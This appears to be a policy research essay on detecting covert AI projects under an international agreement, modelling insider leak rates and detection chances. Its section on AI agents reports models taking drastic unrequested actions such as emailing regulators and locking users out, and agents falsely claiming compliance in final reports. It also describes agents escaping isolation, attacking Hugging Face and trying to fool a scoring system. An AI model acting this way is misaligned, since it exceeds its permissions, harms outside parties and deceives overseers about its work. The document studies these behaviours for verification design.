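Unlike a human whistleblower, an agent would have no career, family or freedom to lose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each present in 40 to 80 percent of cases. Whether an agent reports depends instead on its training, instructions and tools.

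### Refusing, telling the user and reporting

An agent can respond to a forbidden task in several ways, but only a report to an authority reaches outsiders directly.

| Response | Who finds out | Effect if the project's leaders ordered the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the task | The user | Delays the work, or stops it if no other system will do it |
| Telling the user that the task breaks the agreement | The user | Little, unless the user didn't know |
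| Reporting to an authority | People outside the project | Could expose the project |

Telling the user could still matter in a project that keeps its staff in the dark, because it would create another potential whistleblower.

Refusals by AI systems matter because automation may remove the people who would have refused. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, cites earlier experiments suggesting that AI agents are more likely than human agents to go along with profitable misconduct. People were also more likely to request it from an AI. These experiments involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request to break a treaty.

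### Models that email regulators

The best-known example of a model contacting outsiders comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company, with access to email. It had been instructed to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience, even against normal procedures. While answering a simple question from a simulated user, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. The question was only loosely related to the fraud, but before the user could intervene, the model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, with copies to the SEC and the news organization ProPublica.

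The email would have been a useful tip if the fraud had been real. It gave the date of an internal memo, mentioned board minutes and warned that the company would destroy the original data on November 14.

The model's behavior depended heavily on its instructions and tools. According to Anthropic, the model frequently took drastic action when it faced extreme wrongdoing, had command-line access and was given instructions such as "take initiative." This included locking users out of systems and emailing the media and the police. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat milder actions. A covert project would have no reason to encourage its models to act boldly for the public good, so their behavior under ordinary instructions matters more.

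Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, or 9 to 14 percent. These counts cover all kinds of drastic action, so the rate of reporting to outsiders must be lower. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behavior.

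Others can run similar tests cheaply. The programmer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, which puts many models through the same scenarios and uses another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge the results. Willison, a software developer who reran part of it, estimated that a full run could cost around $10. A verification authority could therefore afford to test every widely used model and retest whenever a new version came out.

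### What agents disclose about their own violations

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents in realistic work environments and, when an agent breaks a rule, classifies what it tells the user about the violation in its final report. The table shows the results for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Violations judged | Falsely claimed to have complied | Described the action but not as a violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
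|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Models that broke more rules tended to disclose fewer of their violations. The six that broke the most disclosed between 1 and 9 of their 19 or 20 violations, while the other six disclosed most of theirs. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never falsely claimed to have complied, but the researchers judged only ten violations by Qwen and five by DeepSeek.

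This is a problem even for a laboratory that wants to comply with an AI agreement. If its agents strayed into restricted research, a manager who read only their final reports might never find out. Models that are more likely to break the agreement might also be less likely to report having done so.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents could have reported real wrongdoing, but apparently none did. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

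METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. One decided not to take part, but another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which tried to.

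Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the shared message board instead, as if the other agents were a suitable authority. One that saw a private key in the logs asked the board to contain the problem urgently.

The board did restrain the agents in at least one case. An agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. But neither agent told a human about the hacking.

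The number of silent agents puts a rough limit on how likely each one was to report. If each had independently had a 0.23 percent chance of alerting someone, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance that none of the 1,300 did so:

$$(1-0.0023)^{1300} \approx 0.05$$

If the agents decided independently, the true chance was therefore probably lower. But many were copies of the same model, and they influenced each other through the message board. A thousand copies of one model may all respond to a violation in the same way, whereas 14 human researchers would each decide separately whether to object. If that model did tend to report violations, though, almost any copy could expose the project.

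The incident shows that agents can recognize wrongdoing and still not report it, even when the company running them would want to know. It is weaker evidence about how agents would behave in covert projects. Many of the agents were trying to cheat, so alerting a human could have ended their attempts. They also had no obvious way to report. In a covert project, the people running the agents would already know about the violation, so an agent would have to reach someone outside.

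METR also relied on AI models to search the transcripts, and the models may have missed something. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called their analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed the models, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which focused on about a week of activity. But the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realizing it, so if any of them raised an alarm earlier, it doesn't seem to have worked.

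Other cases could show whether these agents were unusual. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Researchers could search those incidents for agents that tried to alert someone.

### An agreement on how models behave

Developers could train models to respond differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that countries agree on rules for their models' behavior, including one that models refuse to help violate international treaties. Developers could build this rule into the training data or into the written principles that some of them use to guide training.

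To check compliance, inspectors would repeat parts of the declared training and look for the agreed rule in the training records. They would also confirm that the model in use came from that training. Testing the finished model wouldn't be enough, because current tests can't reliably show how a model tends to behave.

The proposal could fail because users can trick models into breaking their rules, and a developer could secretly undo the training. Most research on preventing the training from being undone considers attackers who use less than 1 percent of the computing power that was used to train the model, but a state might use more than the original training took. The rules of an AI agreement may also change, so a model would need up-to-date information about what is forbidden. And some governments may reject a model that puts a treaty ahead of national interests.

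The proposal's estimate of the development time is "1–100? years." But the rule could take little effort to add, so it may be worth trying even if it isn't reliable. It could also affect projects that inspectors never find. If a covert project started with a declared developer's model, the developer would already have trained the model to refuse, and the project would have to overcome that training before the model was useful.

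### Whether models should report to an authority

The proposed rule would make models refuse to do prohibited research, but the verification authority wouldn't learn anything from a refusal. Countries could also require models to report violations, which would be most useful when few humans know about the work. A model could name the exact job or file in its report. At a declared data center, auditors could check the report against the logs, so they wouldn't need to trust the model.

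False accusations are a serious objection. Models do far more work than any human informant, so even a very low error rate could overwhelm the inspectors. As an invented example, suppose AI agents carry out ten million research tasks a day and wrongly report one in every 100,000. The authority would then receive 100 false reports a day, while the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

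Agents can also badly misunderstand their situation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that a scoring system would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and many spent days looking for ways to fool it. An agent could be just as wrong about whether a project is allowed, since it may have no way to learn what a state has declared.

Someone could also plant evidence to trigger a false report. In Anthropic's test, the company and the fraud were both invented, but the model wrote to regulators. A rival government might plant evidence to embarrass a state that was complying. Anthropic warns that such interventions could misfire if a model has incomplete or misleading information.

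Users may stop trusting a model that could report them. VentureBeat described a backlash against Anthropic after it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had tried to report apparent wrongdoing in tests. Even a company with nothing to hide might worry that a model would wrongly suspect it and send its confidential files to a regulator or a journalist. Governments would have a similar worry about reports sent to an authority that includes their rivals.

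Models could report to their developer first, which would catch some mistakes, but the developer might not pass the report on. California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds that the law defines these incidents narrowly, and that nearly all the cases the paper examines appear to fall outside the definition.

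The most basic problem is that whoever controls a model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its network connection can prevent its reports from reaching anyone. *Deviant Machines* points out that the organization running an agent also controls the records of what the agent did and decides when to disclose them. Reporting by AI systems would therefore be least dependable inside a covert state project, where it would be needed most.

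At declared sites, inspectors could use a separate AI system instead of relying on the research agents to report violations. Scher proposes that declared organizations let an AI screen their code, experiment logs and research documents. It could limit its reports to what human inspectors need to know about compliance, keeping the organization's other secrets private. Everyone would know in advance what the system could report and to whom, which should reduce the loss of trust.

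Inspectors would still have to make sure that the screening took place every time and that nobody could trick the AI doing it, and they would need confidence that the AI wasn't sabotaging it. If the screening worked, it could find mislabeled research on declared machines, but it wouldn't cover code on a hidden cluster.

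## How likely exposure is at each scale

The chance that insiders expose a covert project depends mostly on how many people know about it, how likely each of them is to expose it in a given year, and how long it runs. A simple formula connects the three, but the yearly chance per person is very uncertain.

### A formula for leaks

Suppose $N$ people know about a project, and each has the same small chance of exposing it in any given week, whatever the others do. The project stays secret only if every one of them stays silent every week, so the chances of silence multiply. If $p$ is the yearly reporting rate, the chance that someone exposes the project within $t$ years is:

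$$1-e^{-pNt}$$

The product $pNt$ is the average number of exposures to expect over that time. The chance of exposure is about 10 percent when $pNt$ is 0.1, 63 percent when it is 1, and 90 percent when it is 2.3. People and years count equally, so a secret shared by 100 people for ten years is as likely to be exposed as one shared by 500 people for two.

An engineer exposes a project only if someone takes her warning seriously, so $p$ depends on whether anyone believes her as well as on her courage to report it.

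### Three secrets that came out

The best-known attempt to measure $p$ comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret. He estimated the rate from three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

| Secret | Who exposed it | People counted | Years | Rate per million people per year |
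|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | Edward Snowden, 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to Black men with syphilis | Peter Buxtun, 1972 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | Frederic Whitehurst, 1998 | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and worked backward to find the rate. For PRISM, the simple formula gives nearly the same answer as his:

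$$p = \frac{\ln 2}{30{,}000 \times 6} \approx 3.9 \text{ per million}$$

He used the lowest of the three rates, about 4 in a million, to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

His formula differs slightly from the simple one:

$$1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

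The part in the inner brackets, $1-(1-p)^N$, is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. When few people know, this is almost equal to $pN$, so the two formulas give nearly the same result for a small or medium project. But it can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within two years can't exceed 86 percent, even if a million people know. The simple formula has no such limit and gives only 1.8 years for a faked moon landing to be exposed.

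The 2016 formula also gives wrong results when the number of people who know falls over time. In one example, Grimes starts with 5,000 conspirators and halves their number every ten years. The cumulative chance of exposure peaks at 12 percent after 14 years and then declines, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this error by adding up the risk over time. With that method, the chance in this example would keep rising toward about 30 percent.

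### How far to trust four in a million

Grimes's lowest rate is almost certainly too low for people who know a secret. He counted the NSA's entire staff, though he acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. For Tuskegee, he used the current number of officers in the whole US Public Health Service. The reference scales count only people who understand that the work breaks the agreement, so applying his rate to them makes covert projects look less likely to be exposed than they are.

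If only about 1,070 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the true rate would be 28 times higher. This correction alone would raise the chance that someone exposes the large project within two years from 8 percent to about 90 percent.

On the other hand, Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. Suppose that for every program like PRISM, four others of the same size stayed hidden for the same six years. The chance of exposure over that time would be 20 percent instead of 50, and the rate would be about a third of his figure. If 99 stayed hidden, the rate would be about 69 times lower than his. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may bias the rate upward. He expects his generous headcounts to more than make up for this, and he may be right, but nobody can check.

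The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but in a covert project many of the decisions would have a common cause. An effective security service frightens everyone, and one public arrest could silence hundreds of people. Suppose the medium project has an average reporting rate of 0.23 percent, which would give a 90 percent chance of exposure in two years if decisions were independent. If the state is equally likely to run the project so well that nobody ever talks or so badly that people talk at twice the average rate, the chance falls to about 50 percent. It falls even though the average rate is the same, because the extra leaks all happen in a project that someone would probably have exposed anyway.

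Some insiders also raise concerns for years before anyone listens. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997. Questions about the ethics of the Tuskegee study came up in the mid-1960s, several years before Buxtun exposed it. A verification authority that took such people seriously would raise $p$ without persuading anyone else to come forward.

### What each project would need

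The table applies the simple formula to the three reference scales over two years. The corporate fraud rates are the rough estimates from Dyck and colleagues' work, and they depend on whether 10 or 50 employees know about a typical fraud.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Small (20 people) | Medium (500) | Large (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.0004% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 8% |
| FBI forensics | 0.025% | 1% | 22% | 99% |
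| Corporate fraud, 50 know | 0.06% | 2% | 45% | Over 99% |
| Corporate fraud, ten know | 0.3% | 11% | 95% | Over 99% |

The medium project's chance of exposure ranges from almost zero to near certainty, depending almost entirely on which rate is right. The small project is likely to stay secret at any of these rates. The large project is likely to be exposed at every rate except the lowest, which is also the rate with the most inflated headcount.

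The same formula gives the reporting rate needed for a 90 percent chance of exposure:

$$p = \frac{\ln 10}{Nt} \approx \frac{2.3}{Nt}$$

Over two years, this is about 5.8 percent for the small project, 0.23 percent for the medium one and 0.012 percent for the large one. These rates are roughly 14,000, 560 and 28 times Grimes's lowest rate.

Protections and rewards probably can't raise rates by a factor of hundreds. In healthcare, where rewards are common, employees expose about three times the share of known frauds that they do in other industries. If rewards tripled the lower fraud rate from 0.06 to 0.18 percent, the medium project's chance of exposure would rise from 45 to 83 percent. Rewards could therefore be a very good use of money, but this estimate assumes that staff on a state project start out as willing to talk as corporate employees and find a reward as appealing.

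For the small project, tripling the lower fraud rate raises the chance of exposure only from 2 to 7 percent, and tripling the higher one raises it from 11 to 30 percent. A 90 percent chance would require an average of more than one exposure a year from 20 people the state had picked for loyalty. If AI systems replaced the researchers and left six people, each would need a reporting rate of 19 percent a year, far above what any reward program has produced.

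An agreement can also increase $N$. Suppose another 500 technicians and suppliers see part of the medium project but don't know that it is forbidden. If the authority taught them to recognize an undeclared cluster and they were as willing to report as the other witnesses, the number of witnesses would double. This would have the same effect as doubling the reporting rate and would probably be easier.

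### The AI Futures Project's hidden chips

In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, instead estimated how many chips a state could hide and how far it would get with them. The scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on July 9, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centers that both can audit.

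China might start hiding chips before the agreement begins. In the scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, the forecasters estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting a year early could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That range is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. At one point, the median estimate was 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

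The 1.5 million figure estimates how many chips China could divert by the time the agreement starts, when the United States may already be watching chip sales. One of the forecasters explained that it doesn't account for detection. In the following years, an insider might talk or satellite images might reveal the site, so the number of chips still hidden after two years should be lower on average.

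The forecasters expect the world to have about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. The large reference project would then use 0.5 percent of the total, down from 7 percent in January 2026. A million missing chips would be harder to notice in sales records, but the project would still need thousands of people and a lot of electricity.

Chip smuggling offers a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000 of them. If the median estimate is right, outsiders had seen evidence of less than half of the smuggled chips.

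Even the low estimate, 290,000, is almost 2 percent of the world's stock in January 2026, which is above the top of the forecasters' range. The comparison is inexact because smugglers had several years and the United States did learn about the smuggling. But the forecasters' range seems to depend on export enforcement improving a lot.

Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still describe the uncertainty in their model as substantial. They think more work could improve the analysis significantly.

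### Combining insiders, observers and spies

Insiders are only one of the three groups that could detect a project. The next table gives rough chances that each group would find enough evidence of a covert state project within two years to start an investigation. These chances are judgments informed by the leak formula and each project's visibility.

| Scale | Insiders | Outside observers | Intelligence agencies | All three, if they miss independently | All three, if they miss the same projects |
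|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Medium | 30% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Large | 85% | 60% | 80% | 99% | 85% |

The insider figures for the small and medium projects lie within the range that the FBI case and the lower fraud rate suggest. For the large project, those rates would give at least a 99 percent chance of exposure, but a security service that silenced everyone at once could lower that considerably. The figure for outside observers allows for the possibility that a state splits the large project among many ordinary buildings.

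Past weapons programs give a starting point for intelligence agencies. If half of such programs come to light within five years, and the chance is the same every year, about 24 percent come to light within two:

$$1-2^{-2/5} \approx 0.24$$

The true figure may be lower, because undiscovered programs are missing from the record, or higher, because agencies would be watching from the start. The 25 percent estimate for the medium project is based on the assumption that these errors roughly cancel out.

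The fifth column comes from multiplying the chances that each group misses the project. For the large project, insiders miss 15 percent of the time, observers 40 percent and agencies 20 percent, so all three miss only about 1 percent of the time:

$$0.15 \times 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.012$$

This is too optimistic if the groups tend to miss the same projects, as they probably do. A state that vets its staff carefully is probably also careful to hide its power lines and encrypt its communications. Insiders and intelligence agencies also overlap, because the technician who would accept money from a foreign officer may be the same one who would have gone to the authority.

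Suppose that one large project in five is exceptionally well run. Insiders would expose only 25 percent of these, observers would find none, and agencies would find 20 percent. The other four in five are careless enough that an insider always exposes them. Observers find 75 percent of the careless projects and agencies 95 percent, so each group's overall success is the same as in the table. But the three groups together now miss 12 percent of all large projects instead of 1 percent:

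$$0.2 \times (0.75 \times 1 \times 0.80) = 0.12$$

Nearly everything they miss is a well-run project, and those are also the projects most likely to succeed.

The last column assumes that every project the best group misses also escapes the other two. This gives the lower limit for combined detection, since adding a group never removes a detection. Combined detection could be better than the independent estimate if the groups help each other. Analysts can use an engineer's tip to decide where to point a satellite, and recruiters can use a satellite image of a site to look for people who live nearby. This could matter a lot for the medium project, where satellites are poor at finding a site but useful for checking one.

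The chance of detection within two years is perhaps 4 percent for the small project, 40 percent for the medium one and 90 percent for the large one. The medium figure could easily be 15 or 70 percent. These estimates exclude reports from AI systems.

Other states would accept fewer cases than this, because the authority still has to confirm its suspicions. If inspectors could prove 60 percent of the violations detected at medium sites, the chance of both detecting and proving a violation there would be about 24 percent.

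### Exposure in time

Two years may be too long to wait. Timely detection means that other states find out early enough to respond before the violator gains a decisive result. If the project needs $T$ years to get there and other states need $r$ years to confirm the report and act, an insider has to expose it within $T-r$ years:

$$1-e^{-pN(T-r)}$$

If $r$ is longer than $T$, the chance of a timely exposure is zero, no matter how many people are ready to talk. The table assumes that other states need six months to respond and uses the lower fraud rate of 0.06 percent.

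| Time the project needs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 2% | 36% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 11% | 94% | Over 99% |

In four months, the medium project could train one large model, which would break the agreement but probably wouldn't give the project a decisive lead by itself. How long a covert project would need to get such a lead is much harder to estimate.

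According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At that speed, even if detection took as long as it did for past weapons programs, there would usually be time to respond.

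The main reason is a shortage of chips. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the rest of the world uses roughly 100 million for AI research. One forecaster argues that better algorithms can spread to a covert project but computing power can't. The plan therefore lets declared projects grow by adding chips and slows research on algorithms.

The decade may not apply to an agreement that stops AI development altogether. Under Plan A, a hidden project has to catch up with declared projects that keep improving, but if everyone else has stopped, it only has to keep making progress. A member of the AI Futures Project made this point in the group's online discussion of the scenario, about a stricter plan in which states destroy the factories that make advanced chips. He argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage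 under Plan A but might gain a real one under the stricter plan. After years of slow progress, it could be close to fully automating AI research, and might reach superintelligence a few years later.

A supporter of the stricter plan replied that the violator would also find it harder to gain power from a clever model in a world with few chips and robots. He added that most chips probably fail after about five years of use, so a hidden cluster would shrink unless the violator could get new ones. Both points seem reasonable, but neither matters much if the violator mainly uses the model for hacking or designing a biological weapon, which may not need many robots.

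The agreement's starting date also affects how much time there is to detect a violation. The forecasters consider covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI systems have taken over the coding in AI research, because a violator would then need less time and fewer people. A state that gathers chips a year before the agreement starts has another advantage, because its insiders have no violation to report during that year.

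The forecasters expect that by 2040, better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, will make them very confident that no covert project exists. Without that technology, they are less sure, but they still think a covert project as large as the one in their scenario would very likely be discovered. A state deciding whether to sign in the next few years would have to rely on this less certain judgment.

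### What the violator believes

A covert project that never starts is better than one that other states detect. A government deciding whether to cheat can compare what it would gain if the project succeeded, $G$, with what it would lose if other states caught it in time, $L$. If it thinks the chance of being caught is $q$, and cares only about these two outcomes, cheating looks worthwhile when:

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L$$

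Given the estimates of $q$ above, the loss would have to be at least 24 times the gain to deter the small project, 1.5 times to deter the medium one, and a ninth of the gain to deter the large one. These figures understate the loss required, because they count every detection within two years as timely.

The AI Futures Project argues that China would not find a covert project worth trying. To win, the project would have to both stay hidden and progress quickly enough, and its forecasters put the chance of this at less than 10 percent in their scenario. That combined figure doesn't show how likely they think detection is. For example, a project with a 50 percent chance of staying hidden and a 15 percent chance of being fast enough would have a 7.5 percent chance of doing both.

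Getting caught can hurt a state much more than moving too slowly. Other states may respond with sanctions or an attack, whereas a state that stays hidden but moves too slowly loses only the money it spent and can keep trying. A government that doesn't expect to be caught might therefore be tempted even by a 10 percent chance of winning.

A reader of the forecasters' blog raises the further objection that China might gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its covert project never won, because slowing down the United States could be a goal in itself. If China wanted American development to stay slow, the threat of ending the agreement would still deter it from cheating, but less so if it expected the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

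The supporter of the stricter plan is more optimistic about deterrence. He puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, and expects other states to bomb it if it were found. He thinks the United States and China would know this and not try. Another participant answered that fear of AI isn't enough to prevent cheating, because each side can still gain power by building a more capable model than the agreement allows. The supporter replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain from breaking them.

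With a 70 percent chance of exposure, a government would still cheat if it expected to gain more than 2.3 times what it stood to lose. The threat of bombing would make the expected loss much larger, but only if the government believed that another state would risk a war over a data center, which is hard to believe when the government has nuclear weapons. Sanctions, lost access to chips and the end of the agreement are smaller threats, but a violator may take them more seriously.

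The evidence also has to be clear enough for other states to act on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, and the discussion below it question whether the threat of retaliation would work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other will see it. The only sign that an AI project is getting out of control might be a disagreement among experts. A ban on unmonitored clusters would reduce such disputes, but a violator could still hope that other governments would argue about the evidence until it no longer mattered.

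Leaders may also misjudge the risk. Officials who want to run a covert project have a reason to assure them that nobody will talk, and a security service may not admit that it can't watch 500 people. A leader may therefore expect a 10 percent chance of detection when the real figure is 40 percent. The project would then begin, and other states would have to catch it instead of deterring it. A leader could also overestimate the risk, because nobody running a covert project can be sure that none of its staff already works for a foreign agency. A cautious leader might cancel the project for that reason alone.

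When a leader underestimates intelligence agencies, the agencies can do little to correct the mistake without revealing how they work. A secret new satellite sensor may catch a violator but won't deter one. The verification authority can be more open, because a reporting channel works better when everyone knows about it. It can publish the rewards, the terms of asylum and the deadline for inspections, where both the leader and the project's staff can read them.
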